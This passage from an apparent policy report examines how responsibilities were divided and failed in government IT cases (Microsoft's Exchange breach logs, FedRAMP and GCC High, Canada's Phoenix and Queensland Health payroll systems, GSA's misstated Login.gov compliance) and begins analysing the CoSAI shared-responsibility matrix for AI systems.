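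State could see this log only because it had bought Microsoft's more expensive G5 licence, which few if any other victims had. The log was very good evidence. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in it.

But a licence alone would not have been enough. The board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's team had spent three years dealing with unusual mailbox access before it detected this breach.

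The Commerce Department, which had the cheaper licence, learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June, a week after State had raised the alarm. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging, but it could not supply the extra logs for the earlier period because it had never collected them for Commerce. It first told Commerce that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later put the date at 6 June. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also had trouble checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims didn't have the logs either.

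Capital One failed to perform one of its own duties, although it had ample means to do so. State was able to find a failure by its vendor only because it had paid for the log that revealed it. A responsibility matrix would have given State and Commerce the same duty to monitor access to their mail, but Commerce did not have the log it needed to do this. An agency that chose the cheaper licence was therefore also deciding, perhaps without realising it, how much of its monitoring duty it could perform.

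The board said that charging extra for security logs "should stop". It wanted a minimum standard under which vendors log all access to customers' business data, including their own, keep the logs for at least six months and provide them at no additional charge. It also asked FedRAMP to require free customer access to such logs. Microsoft had already announced in July 2023, days after the intrusion became public, that customers on its standard plan would get many of the premium logs at no extra charge, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days by default instead of 90.

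Customers presumably still pay for log storage through the basic price. That seems better than selling logs as an optional extra, since an agency may not know which log it needs until after an attack. But including logs does not give an agency a team like the State Department's, and the board accepted that many customers would still need further tools to analyse the logs.

Warning the victims also went poorly. Microsoft sent emails, text messages and pop-up alerts, but some recipients took them for spam. Bacon thought his looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed his password directly. He only later learned from the FBI that someone had broken into his account. Legal limits initially prevented Microsoft from telling agencies which of their employees had lost data from personal accounts. The FBI eventually arranged for someone to contact every account owner it had identified. Under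 a row that says "vendor notifies affected users", Microsoft would have met its duty by sending the messages, even if no recipient believed them.

Microsoft also faced different consequences from Capital One. The OCC could fine a bank and dictate its repairs, while the board could only make recommendations. The board urged Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with specific deadlines. In the comment *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant effort to improve its basic security, including its Secure Future Initiative programme.

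### How FedRAMP came to authorise GCC High

While the board was investigating Exchange Online, FedRAMP was in a long dispute with Microsoft over Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of services for some of the government's most sensitive information. In March 2026 ProPublica, a US non-profit news organisation, published an account of the dispute based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

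The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after its staff and an outside assessor had reviewed it. FedRAMP then began its review and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how each service encrypted data moving between servers, agreeing to start with Exchange Online alone. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the way the data was encrypted and decrypted. By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still did not have the diagrams. FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

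But agencies could use the product during the review, and by then it had spread through the government and among defence contractors. In December 2023 the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft at a meeting with FedRAMP. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team completed its review of only two of the many services and found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

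FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, largely because refusal would have affected the agencies already using it. It attached conditions for continued oversight and a cover report, in which it warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the package carefully and put their questions to Microsoft. FedRAMP had failed to get those answers in more than four years, so a smaller agency seems unlikely to do better.

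Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had fixed problems where possible, and had never received the reviewers' final criticism. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, admitted that the company's diagrams always lacked something, but blamed FedRAMP's lack of a standard for them. He also argued that evaluating the product was the job of the assessors FedRAMP had approved, and that FedRAMP should have taken any complaint to them. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer written questions about GCC High, but said that the programme had undergone "significant reforms" and that its role is to assess whether vendors have given agencies sufficient information.

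Bergin has a point, because evidence is hard to supply when nobody has specified its form. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. The official description of FedRAMP's role doesn't resolve the problem either, because FedRAMP's own reviewers had concluded that poor documentation made it harder for agencies to make informed decisions.

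The outside assessors may have been a weak safeguard. A former FedRAMP reviewer said Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had paid to assess GCC High, privately admitted struggling to get the information they needed. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product. It stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire declined to respond.

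One of the unknown risks was that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain the Justice Department's systems. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to do this work unless it had granted a waiver, and the security plan Microsoft had given it did not mention foreign engineers. Officials later learned about them from a ProPublica investigation. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the arrangement before 2020, and it has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

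## Two shared payroll systems: Phoenix and Queensland Health

FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies already depended on it. Canada and the Australian state of Queensland got into a similar position with new payroll systems. In both cases, officials had ample warning that the system was not ready, but by then they felt unable to turn back. Payroll is a useful case because nobody disputes that the goal is to pay people the right amount on time.

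A government shared service is a public body that runs a function, such as payroll or purchasing, for many other public bodies. GSA's cloud.gov is one example. Shared services are usually meant to save money, since one team running one system should cost less than dozens of teams running their own. The bodies served are customers in a sense, but they often can't switch to another provider.

*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) quotes a Western Australian regulator that in 2011 could not find one fully successful shared system in Australia's public sector. Western Australia had spent 401 million Australian dollars for minimal savings. The regulator's explanation was that agencies have different needs, so a system modified to suit them all is expensive and prone to error, while a standard system leaves each agency to pay for adapting to it.

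### Who had to do what under Phoenix

Canada began replacing its 40-year-old federal pay system in 2009. The system covered 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, with a payroll of about 22 billion Canadian dollars a year. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department in charge, planned new pay software called Phoenix for all of these employees, and a shared pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, for 46 of the departments.

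The government expected to save $70 million a year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Most of the savings would come from replacing about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, who enter pay changes and correct errors, with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at the pay centre. The 55 departments that the centre did not serve kept their own advisers.

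| Party | Written duty | Limits in practice |
|---|---|---|
| PSPC | Build, run and maintain Phoenix; instruct its users | Approved budget of $155 million for the software |
| Pay centre (part of PSPC) | Enter pay changes for 46 departments | Advisers handled about 150 employees' files each, against a planned 200 |
| Departments | Supply accurate data on time; keep their personnel systems compatible; review and authorise pay | No vote on the launch; restricted access to Phoenix |
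| Treasury Board Secretariat, which supports the government as employer | Guide departments on pay policy | No authority over the project |
| IBM | Help design, customise and install the software | Could advise a delay but not order one |

These duties are reasonably clear, but PSPC, the Secretariat and the departments also had a "shared accountability" for paying employees. They were jointly accountable for the result itself, which none of them could achieve alone, whereas Amazon uses "shared" to describe separate jobs.

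### Fitting Phoenix to its budget

In spring 2012 IBM told PSPC that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and install. PSPC did not consider asking for more than the $155 million it had. Instead, the three PSPC executives running the project worked with IBM to shrink it. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, dropped some tests, assigned fewer staff and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

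One of the postponed functions was automatic processing of retroactive pay, which an employee might be owed after filling in for a manager. Departments submitted many requests for this "acting pay" after the fact, so advisers had to process them by hand. In 2017 acting pay requests made up about a quarter of all outstanding requests.

PSPC had listed 984 functions that advisers would need at launch. Auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the remaining 81 had failed PSPC's tests, and PSPC never retested them. It also did not test Phoenix as a whole.

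PSPC had planned a pilot to test whether Phoenix was ready, in which one department would try it while the old system went on paying its staff. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch.

The pay centre was struggling too. In mid-2015 it could handle only about 69,000 of the 92,000 employees' files PSPC had given it. The executives didn't hire more advisers or revise their forecast that Phoenix would more than double each adviser's output. They then transferred another 92,000 files.

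### Warnings without a vote

PSPC required each department to complete a readiness checklist, and some warned that errors in data transferred from the old system could leave hundreds of employees with the wrong pay or none. PSPC condensed the checklists into "dashboards", which in February 2016 showed the departments as ready, but it could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the measures. A shared service can also mislead its customers about itself, as the US sign-in service Login.gov did when it misstated its compliance.

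The Treasury Board Secretariat was worried enough to hire Gartner, a consultancy. Gartner reported on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments with simple pay and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider the report before launching Phoenix less than two weeks later.

In late January, 14 departments, including some of the largest, told PSPC they had significant concerns, such as unclear roles and failed tests. PSPC then briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and their associates, the senior officials who run departments. It assured them that it had either solved the problems or had procedures to deal with them. The deputy ministers were responsible for paying their own staff, but the forum where PSPC briefed them was advisory and could not formally challenge the launch. Deputy ministers from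 the customer departments did not sit on any body that oversaw Phoenix.

PSPC's deputy minister could presumably have stopped the Phoenix launch. But everything he heard about the project came from the three executives, who told him on 18 February that everything was ready and left out the serious problems they knew about. An outside firm had also reviewed Phoenix and approved the launch, but the executives had authority over the reviewers and approved their interview list, which contained only project staff.

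IBM had also advised a delay, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Beth Bell of IBM told a Senate committee that the executives had refused because the pay advisers had already received their notices. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so after the failure, but her account fits PSPC's statement to the deputy ministers in January that it lacked the money and advisers to keep the old system going.

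### Departments that could not check the pay

Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. PSPC took four months to recognise that the pay problems were serious. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), about half of employees had an error in their 19 April 2017 pay, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. By June 2017 the 46 departments using the pay centre had 494,500 outstanding pay requests, five times as many as before the launch. Across the government, uncorrected errors came to more than $520 million, including money the government owed to 51,000 people and money that 59,000 people owed it.

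Departments had to review and authorise pay, which should have caught some of this, since they knew who had worked and at what grade. But PSPC had found that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it restricted access during those periods. It often told departments only at the last minute when they could use the system, and their staff had to do the checks in the evening or at weekends. Sometimes they could not check the pay at all before it went out.

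The departments were also at fault. Phoenix needed a new employee's details on the first day of work, and PSPC found that departments sent them 8 to 10 days late on average. None of the seven departments the auditors examined was tracking how accurate or timely its data was.

A few organisations found ways to work around Phoenix. Statistics Canada kept its existing pay system for the temporary staff it hired for the 2016 census. The prison service adapted its own shift software to send data to Phoenix, which could not automatically handle complicated shift rules. Both had systems of their own to use, while the 46 departments that had given up their pay advisers had much less to work with.

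The estimated cost of fixing Phoenix kept rising. In late 2017, Auditor General Michael Ferguson expected it to be "much more" than the $540 million then projected over three years, according to paNOW's *Highlights from the fall 2017 report of auditor general Michael Ferguson* (2017). By July 2018, a Senate committee put the government's unplanned spending at about $2.2 billion. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Ferguson also told MPs that rehiring had taken the number of pay advisers above the original 1,200.

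### Queensland's absent customer

Queensland began its own shared services programme in 2003. CorpTech, a technology unit in the state treasury, was to provide finance and payroll systems for the whole government. In 2006, the health department, Queensland Health, made CorpTech responsible for maintaining its personnel software. The supplier of the department's ageing payroll system, LATTICE, had announced that it would end support after June 2008.

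In December 2007 the State of Queensland contracted IBM to deliver the new systems across government, starting with an interim payroll for Queensland Health. CorpTech managed the contract. Queensland Health, which had about 78,000 people to pay, had no contract with IBM.

The contract was also vague about who would define what the payroll system had to do. IBM was to determine Queensland Health's critical requirements "in conjunction with" a state body called the Solution Design Authority. The parties allowed about two weeks for this and later added two more. John Gray, a solicitor who advised the inquiry, thought the state should have kept a casting vote or defined the minimum requirements itself.

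IBM argued before the inquiry that a software developer knows what correct pay is only if the customer explains the rules. Chesterman, the retired judge who led the inquiry, partly agreed, calling Queensland Health "passive, perhaps lazy" in communicating its needs. But he thought IBM should also have checked that the requirements would produce a working payroll, because it was designing the system as well as building it and had sold itself as experienced in such work. Sitting beside the payroll clerks and watching them work would have been a good way to check, but nobody did this because there wasn't time.

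Both criticisms seem fair. IBM could not have guessed the hospital pay rules, but it chose to start from a payroll system built for the state's housing department, which had no rosters and only a few groups of pay rules, while Queensland Health had 221 groups.

The parties changed the contract about 220 times, often because someone had missed a requirement, and these changes helped raise payments to IBM for the payroll from $6.2 million to $25.7 million. A $9 million change in mid-2009 was meant to settle the requirements for good but did not.

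### Queensland Health's attempts to leave

Queensland Health officials saw the danger early and in August 2008 recommended that the department leave the shared programme and either deal with IBM directly or look for alternatives. Their director-general took the recommendation to Malcolm Grierson, who ran the Department of Public Works, by then CorpTech's parent department. Grierson replied that shared services were government policy and that only the cabinet could release Queensland Health, which stayed in the programme.

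CorpTech could enforce the contract, but it did not. Its lawyers recommended formally notifying IBM that it was in breach for missing its deadlines. Grierson preferred to negotiate, and a CorpTech official described a draft of the notice as "volcanic". The state never sent the notice while the system was being built. Queensland Health, which most needed the contract enforced, therefore depended on another department's willingness to enter a dispute.

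By October 2008 IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria for the wider programme, and its forecast of the total cost had nearly doubled. The state dropped the rest of the programme in early 2009 and kept IBM on for the health payroll only. Officials overlooked what this meant for the payroll, which was an interim system with minimal functions because IBM was supposed to finish it later. When the inquiry asked the senior officials and politicians involved, including the premier, what was to happen to the unfinished part, all of them said they had given it no thought.

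In July 2009 a Queensland Health project director drafted a memo to the health minister warning that the three-way arrangement had weakened control of the project and that the system was poor. His superiors agreed with the substance but decided to raise the concerns orally, and the memo never reached the minister.

### The vote to go live

In 2010 Queensland Health had much more say than Canada's departments ever did. One of its senior officials chaired the project board, which made the final decision. CorpTech and IBM also had seats on the board, so IBM helped decide whether its own work was good enough.

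The board had clear evidence from Brett Cowan, an independent tester, who had found large numbers of defects and warned that there were probably more. The system would have failed under the original criteria, but in January 2010 the parties changed the contract so that serious defects no longer counted against the system if there was a plan to manage them. Many of those plans relied on payroll staff correcting errors by hand.

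On 14 March 2010 the board asked each of its members and advisers whether to launch, and nobody objected. The new system then left many employees without pay and paid even more the wrong amount. Queensland Health eventually got a working payroll, but it needed about 1,000 people to process the data. Chesterman cites an estimated cost of $1.2 billion over eight years. KPMG put the cost of running the system at $416.6 million for the three years to June 2013, according to Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster*.

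The members went ahead mainly because they feared that LATTICE would collapse and nobody would be paid. Adrian Shea of Queensland Health said that the board could always have refused, but that it had "very little option" except to go ahead. The fear had some basis, because the supplier no longer supported LATTICE, and both the manager who knew the payroll best and the head of the team maintaining it thought the risk was serious.

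But CorpTech had a team keeping LATTICE running and would have continued to do so. The payroll manager herself thought the system might have lasted another six months, although she expected any real delay to be much longer. Chesterman concluded that the board should have postponed the launch and made a determined effort to extend support for LATTICE. Even if the danger of LATTICE failing was high, he said, the members still had to weigh it against Cowan's warnings. That seems right, because the board was comparing a possible failure of the old system with a near-certain failure of the new one.

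### Who took the blame

In a message accompanying his audits, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) wrote that it was "as if the Phoenix project was set up to avoid responsibility". Formal documents gave the launch decision to the three Phoenix executives, but there was no record of anyone making it. He blamed the executives for the project's failures and held the deputy minister accountable for what happened under him, even though the deputy minister's staff had kept the risks from him. He also held two governments accountable, the first for setting up the project without proper oversight and the second for launching it.

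IBM is not on this list, and PSPC later hired it and others to help analyse the pay problems. The executives' only penalty was losing that year's performance pay. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts said it was "appalled and angry" to learn this.

Queensland was harsher on individuals and on IBM. Shea and Michael Kalimnios, the official who chaired the board, lost their jobs. Kalimnios was the only witness Chesterman credited with accepting responsibility. *Qld Health's payroll disaster* (Palmer, 2013) reported that the two people criticized most strongly, a former head of CorpTech and a contractor, had already retired. The state barred IBM from future contracts, according to Technology Decisions' *Queensland Government bans IBM from future contracts* (2013).

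Queensland did not recover its losses. Chesterman found that IBM shared responsibility for the failure, but he identified no breach of contract, because the two sides had kept agreeing to changes that authorised each departure from it. After the launch, the state also settled with IBM, which ended its claim. Chesterman listed IBM's threat to sue and the fear of an unsupported system among the influences on that decision, but concluded that ending IBM's services would not have risked a catastrophic collapse. The premier was still considering legal action in August 2013, according to headlines in iTnews' *Queensland Health's payroll probe*, although the state had already settled.

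### Unclear duties or no power to stop

One explanation for both failures is that people did not know who was supposed to do what. The evidence for this is good in Queensland, where the contract left the requirements to be settled jointly and the state's auditor-general could not tell which official was responsible for the whole project. Canada had some of the same trouble, as PSPC's instructions to departments were ambiguous and its contingency plan did not specify who would carry it out.

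But the departments' inability to stop Phoenix explains its launch in Canada better than unclear duties do. The duties were clear enough, since the executives decided whether to launch and the departments knew they had to pay their staff. A RACI table would have listed the departments as accountable for paying staff and at most consulted on the launch. A clearer table would have made this mismatch easier to see, but wouldn't have let the departments act on it.

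Queensland shows that a vote is not enough either. Queensland Health was already asking to leave the programme in 2008, but it could not. In 2010 it could have refused the new system, but it no longer believed it had a fallback. Canada had weakened its own fallback by giving the pay advisers notice. The savings were supposed to come from dismantling the old arrangement, so the faster a government collected them, the harder it became to refuse the new one. A city could create the same problem by dismissing the caseworkers who used to pre-screen benefits claims before it knew that its benefits assistant worked. It would still have the right to switch the assistant off, but would struggle to do so without those caseworkers.

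The Auditor General suggested that another cause was a culture in which public servants fear mistakes and avoid telling superiors hard truths, though this was his own view and not an audit finding. The explanation fits Queensland's unanimous board quite well, but it fits Canada less well, because 14 departments there did speak up.

If every department had a veto, any one of the 101 could block a system that the others needed. The Auditor General of Canada recommended a milder measure, an oversight body that includes the heads of the departments concerned. PSPC agreed, but said that a selected group of department heads would represent the rest. The Treasury Board Secretariat agreed to ensure independent reviews before key decisions on government-wide projects.

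Gartner's proposal would have reduced the need for a veto. A few departments would have gone first, with both systems calculating the same pay, so PSPC could have compared the results and found errors while the old system was still available. PSPC said it did not have the money or advisers this would have required. Queensland had decided early against a full parallel test with LATTICE. According to David Manfield, a systems expert who advised the inquiry, it did not revisit that decision even after testers had found many defects.

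## Login.gov: a shared service that misstated its compliance

For more than three years, the General Services Administration (GSA) told US agencies in writing that Login.gov, the shared sign-in service it runs for them, met a federal identity standard. Login.gov had never met that standard. The agencies had no warning of the problem, whereas Canada's departments heard before the launch that Phoenix was in trouble. GSA also buys AI for the government, but in this case it was the supplier.

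### What the standard required

GSA launched Login.gov in 2017 so that people could use one account for many government websites. More than 40 federal and state agencies had adopted it by the time of *Identity Verification* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Login.gov provides authentication, which checks that the person signing in controls the account, for instance by sending a code to their phone. It also provides identity proofing, which checks that the person who opened the account is who they claim to be. An agency that pays benefits needs both, because otherwise a thief could open an account in a claimant's name.

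NIST's guidelines define three identity assurance levels, and each agency chooses one based on the harm a false identity could cause. At level 1 (IAL1), the service accepts the identity a user claims without checking it. Level 2 (IAL2) requires evidence, such as a driving licence, and a check that it belongs to the person presenting it. At level 3, the person must appear before trained staff.

Identity proofing has three steps. The service first works out which of many people with the same name is applying. It then checks that the applicant's licence is genuine and that its details match official records. Finally, it compares the applicant with the photo on the licence, either physically or by biometrically matching a selfie.

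Login.gov left out the last step. It did check that the applicant held a phone registered in the right name, which would stop many strangers. But a relative with access to someone's licence, Social Security number and phone might have passed.

### What GSA knew and what it told others

GSA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, published the findings in March 2023 in *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*. She summarised them for Congress later that month in *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov* (Ochoa, 2023). The table combines her dates with those in GAO's audit and in Nextgov's *GSA officials misled agencies about Login-dot-gov*.

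| Date | Inside GSA | What GSA told others |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Some of the Login.gov team already knew of the gap, according to some interviewees | From September, agreements with customers claimed IAL2 |
| 2019 | Login.gov's leaders and staff discussed the gap | GSA began charging for IAL2 |
| 2020 | Officials learned that IAL2 services were not available | Customers heard nothing about it |
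| June 2021 | The division running Login.gov suspended work on biometric comparison | Customers heard nothing about it |
| September 2021 | The gap remained | A funding bid stated that Login.gov complied with IAL2 |
| February 2022 | An internal review was under way | GSA told customers, and then the funding board, that there was a problem |

The inspector general found the false claim in 18 agreements. GSA billed 22 agencies more than $10 million, but that sum covers other services as well as the supposed IAL2 checks, so the overcharge was presumably smaller. GSA kept billing for IAL2 even after telling customers that the service didn't comply.

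The funding bid was worth much more. The Technology Modernization Board, which pays for improvements to agencies' systems and has GSA among its members, awarded Login.gov just over $187 million.

### How a clear duty failed

The Login.gov agreements were clear, unlike Queensland's contract with IBM. Each agency decided how much assurance it needed, and GSA had to provide it. GSA controlled the software, so it could have added the comparison or stopped selling the service as IAL2. A responsibility matrix would have correctly assigned identity proofing to GSA.

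The only evidence of compliance that customer agencies received was GSA's own statement. They relied on a control that did not exist, and nothing in ordinary use would have shown them this. An account that had completed two of the three steps presumably looked the same to them as one that had completed all three. If an impostor later collected someone's benefits, the agency would have had to trace the fraud back to a check it didn't operate.

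The customers also had good reasons to trust GSA. It was part of the same government, and in 2019 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, had told them to use shared identity services where available. That year GSA's chief information officer signed Login.gov's authorisation to operate, which stated that the system could support level 1 or 2, so an agency that asked for the document would have found the same claim there.

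An official who had read the standard could have opened an account and seen that Login.gov did not meet IAL2, because it never asked for a selfie or an appointment. This suggests that the gap was not well hidden, but checking for it was not part of any customer's job. It is hard to blame the customers much for missing it, since people use a shared service partly to avoid reading the standard.

GSA eventually uncovered the problem itself. Its internal review found that several employees had known about it, and its lawyers referred possible misconduct to the inspector general in April 2022.

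### GSA's explanation

Dave Zvenyach, who headed the division that ran Login.gov, decided in 2021 not to pursue selfie matching. The division cited concern that facial recognition discriminates. The concern was reasonable. NIST itself later drafted performance thresholds and testing requirements to address differences in accuracy by race and skin tone, and proposed a new level for lower-risk services that would not require biometrics. The IRS was also retreating from a selfie requirement when GSA told its customers about Login.gov.

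The standard did not strictly require facial recognition, though. A clerk could compare the applicant with their ID photo, and Login.gov later offered this at post offices. Few people might have chosen this option. In a trial in early 2024, only 1,138 of the 48,505 people who passed identity proofing did so in person. GSA could fairly have concluded that an IAL2 service without facial recognition would be inconvenient and told agencies that it would not offer one. But its reasons for rejecting the technology don't explain why it claimed to comply, which it had been doing for almost three years before Zvenyach's decision.

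The February 2022 notice attributed the noncompliance to the decision against facial recognition, so customers wrongly concluded that Login.gov had complied until then. GSA was no more candid with the funding board. It told the board that the bid contained statements that "could be interpreted" as claiming compliance, although GSA had stated explicitly in the bid that Login.gov "complies".

Sonny Hashmi led the Federal Acquisition Service, the part of GSA above the division. In his reply to the inspector general, he wrote that GSA officials had learned of the discrepancy in January 2022. The inspector general found that senior leaders in the division had learned of it at several points over the previous three years. Both accounts can be true if Hashmi meant officials above the division. In that case, the information took years to reach officials one or two levels up, which would fit one Login.gov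 worker's statement to investigators that "no one was at the wheel" for decisions about IAL2. Hashmi blamed a culture that treated oversight as a burden.

GSA agreed with all five of the inspector general's recommendations, which included better management controls and a review of the IAL2 bills. It reassigned Login.gov's director, hired a new one, set up a steering committee and began a "top-to-bottom" review of the programme. It also corrected its websites to say that Login.gov offered only IAL1. The inspector general held the Federal Acquisition Service ultimately responsible for the damage to the division's credibility. In June 2023, a House subcommittee asked for details of the internal review and any discipline, and for documents on outside assessments of Login.gov, according to ExecutiveGov.

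### Certification in 2024

The Kantara Initiative, an industry body whose accredited assessors check identity services against NIST's requirements, certified Login.gov at Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2) on 25 September 2024. The certified service matches a live selfie to the photo on the user's ID, or sends the user to a post office. The older service remained on sale alongside it, according to *General Services Administration's Login.gov announces certification of Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2) compliance* (2024), so customers still have to know which of the two they have bought.

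GAO published its audit a week after GSA announced the certificate, but the findings describe Login.gov before that announcement. Of the 24 large agencies GAO asked, 21 used Login.gov, and 12 of those named its noncompliance as a problem. The Small Business Administration had paused its plans to use Login.gov and spent time investigating the service's costs and security. The Treasury used Login.gov only where IAL1 was enough, and used ID.me, a commercial service, for about 15 applications that needed IAL2. Some agencies would not try the new selfie check until an outside assessor had certified it, which seems sensible.

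The customers valued the service, and 16 of the 21 said it had improved their operations. But they had trouble seeing how well it worked. The Department of Labor told GAO that it could not monitor sign-ins to its applications in real time, which it considered essential for spotting security threats. It had asked for a dashboard, and GSA had said it would consider one. GAO recommended that GSA agree on deadlines with its customers for fixing such problems. GSA had still not done so as of July 2026, according to *Identity Verification*, congressional testimony by Marisol Cruz Cain (2026), GAO's director for information technology and cybersecurity.

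She also reported that fraudsters had got through the certified process. In a May 2025 contract document, GSA disclosed that suspicious accounts had passed the IAL2 checks. Its anti-fraud team investigated them all, found signs of fraud, and expected such attempts to become much more sophisticated. The certificate could still be correct, because the assessors had confirmed that Login.gov carried out the steps in the standard, and an attacker can sometimes get through all of them.

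Agencies now have less freedom to use another sign-in service. In August 2026 OMB's director ordered them to offer Login.gov on most websites where members of the public sign in. Under Vought (2026), *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, they must also use its identity proofing unless they determine that it doesn't meet a particular service's needs. They remain responsible for having appropriate identity controls whichever service they use, and MeriTalk reports that they have 240 days to complete their own risk assessments. The exception to identity proofing is useful only to an agency that knows what Login.gov does. In 2021, for example, an agency that needed IAL2 would have read its agreement and seen no reason to look for an alternative.

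### What would have exposed the false claim

An independent assessment would almost certainly have caught the missing comparison, because it was a whole step of the process and Kantara has criteria for every mandatory requirement in the standard. Jacob reported in *Kantara Initiative Welcomes the General Services Administration* (2020) that GSA had joined Kantara and intended to put Login.gov through its assessment programme. Login.gov received its certificate four years later, and until then GSA could keep claiming IAL2 without one. If GSA had needed the certificate first, the claim could not have appeared in any of the 18 agreements.

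Certificates can also go out of date. Kantara's programme requires a full assessment every three years and a lighter review in each of the two years between, according to a GSA tender reproduced by SAM Daily (2025). A change made just after one review could go unexamined for about a year. NIST has revised the standard, and Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) listed compliance with the new version as a separate item. As with FedRAMP, the supplier hires its own assessor.

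A right to test would have given customers a check that didn't depend on GSA. One agency could have asked two volunteers to swap licences and phones, then seen whether either could open an account as the other. Such tests can also reveal problems that certification may miss. The Small Business Administration, for example, told GAO that 30 to 40 per cent of its users tried and failed to create an account. One or two of the 22 customers could run the tests and share the results with the rest to avoid duplicated work.

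Neither safeguard helps an agency that has already relied on a false statement, unless someone tells the agency it was false. A duty to correct earlier statements would have applied as soon as responsible officials knew the agreements were wrong. Some of them learned this in 2020, at least a year before customers heard anything.

The correction also has to cover past misstatements. An agency that believed the February 2022 notice might have rechecked only the accounts opened after GSA abandoned facial recognition, even though every account since 2018 had missed the same step. The inspector general recommended a policy of clearly telling each customer whether Login.gov meets the standards and provides what its agreement promises. This is a good rule for describing the service's current state, but it doesn't expressly require GSA to tell customers when its earlier statements were false.

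Even a well-written duty to report false claims would have relied on people in the Login.gov programme to report their own, and Microsoft's slow correction of its crash-dump explanation suggests that private suppliers find this hard too. It would probably work better if staff had to report doubtful claims to someone outside the programme, such as GSA's lawyers, who did act once they knew. A city with a benefits assistant would need this more than Login.gov's customers did, because the city could not tell from the assistant's answers whether the provider had run the safety tests it described. Login.gov's customers could at least have noticed that the service did not ask users for a selfie.

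## The CoSAI matrix for AI systems

FedRAMP's matrix divides up security controls, so it leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI system's answers. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, contains a matrix specifically for AI. It also lists the evidence each party should be able to produce, which Login.gov's customers never received.

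The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of OASIS Open, a standards body. According to Coalition for Secure AI (2026), contributors came from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, and employees of Google and Amazon reviewed the text. Several of these companies sell models or cloud platforms, so they had a stake in how the framework divided duties. The document lists no public bodies among the affiliations. The framework is voluntary and isn't a formal OASIS standard.

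### Five layers and one accountable party

The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

- business and usage: the organisation's rules for using AI, and its compliance with the law
- information: the data the system uses, and staff use of outside AI tools
- application: the software built on the model
- platform: the service that hosts and runs the model
- model provider: the model itself, including its training data and known weaknesses

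Earlier tables, such as Microsoft's, had only usage, application and platform layers. They had no separate layer for the company that trained the model, although that company may not be the one hosting it.

CoSAI describes eight kinds of party, but its main tables have five columns. Four roughly match the provider, platform, integrator and public deployer. The fifth is for companies that supply software for building agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions using other software. The deployer's column is headed "End User/Organization", so it covers both the city and the resident who types the question. A shared column may be fine for a company whose own staff use a chatbot, because the company can train them, but the city can hardly give its residents duties.

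The central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", as in a RACI table. These four rows show how CoSAI applies it:

| Component | Provider | Platform | Agent software supplier | Integrator | User or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
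| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |

Model safety is the easiest row to accept, because the provider trained the model and knows most about it.

Responsibility for filtering is harder to assign because the parties could both follow the table and still disagree. If the integrator's check on the benefits assistant's answers counts as content filtering, the provider is accountable for it and the integrator only supports, but if it counts as an application safety system, the integrator is accountable.

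The organisation is "responsible" for both filtering and application safety. In RACI terms, the city would do the safety work and its contractor would be accountable for it, roughly the reverse of the usual arrangement when a public body hires an integrator. CoSAI may mean something milder by "responsible", such as choosing the settings, but it doesn't define "responsible" or "accountable". In its passage on stopping an agent, it uses the terms the other way round, with the developer responsible for building the override and the organisation accountable for the policy on using it.

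If the integrator fine-tunes the model on the city's past letters, the table makes the provider accountable, although the provider may never see them. The Berkeley guidance seems more sensible, since it points the integrator to the developer's tasks. CoSAI comes close to this elsewhere, where its definition of a model provider includes anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution. But an integrator that tunes a model for one city is probably not distributing it.

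### The benefits assistant on a managed platform

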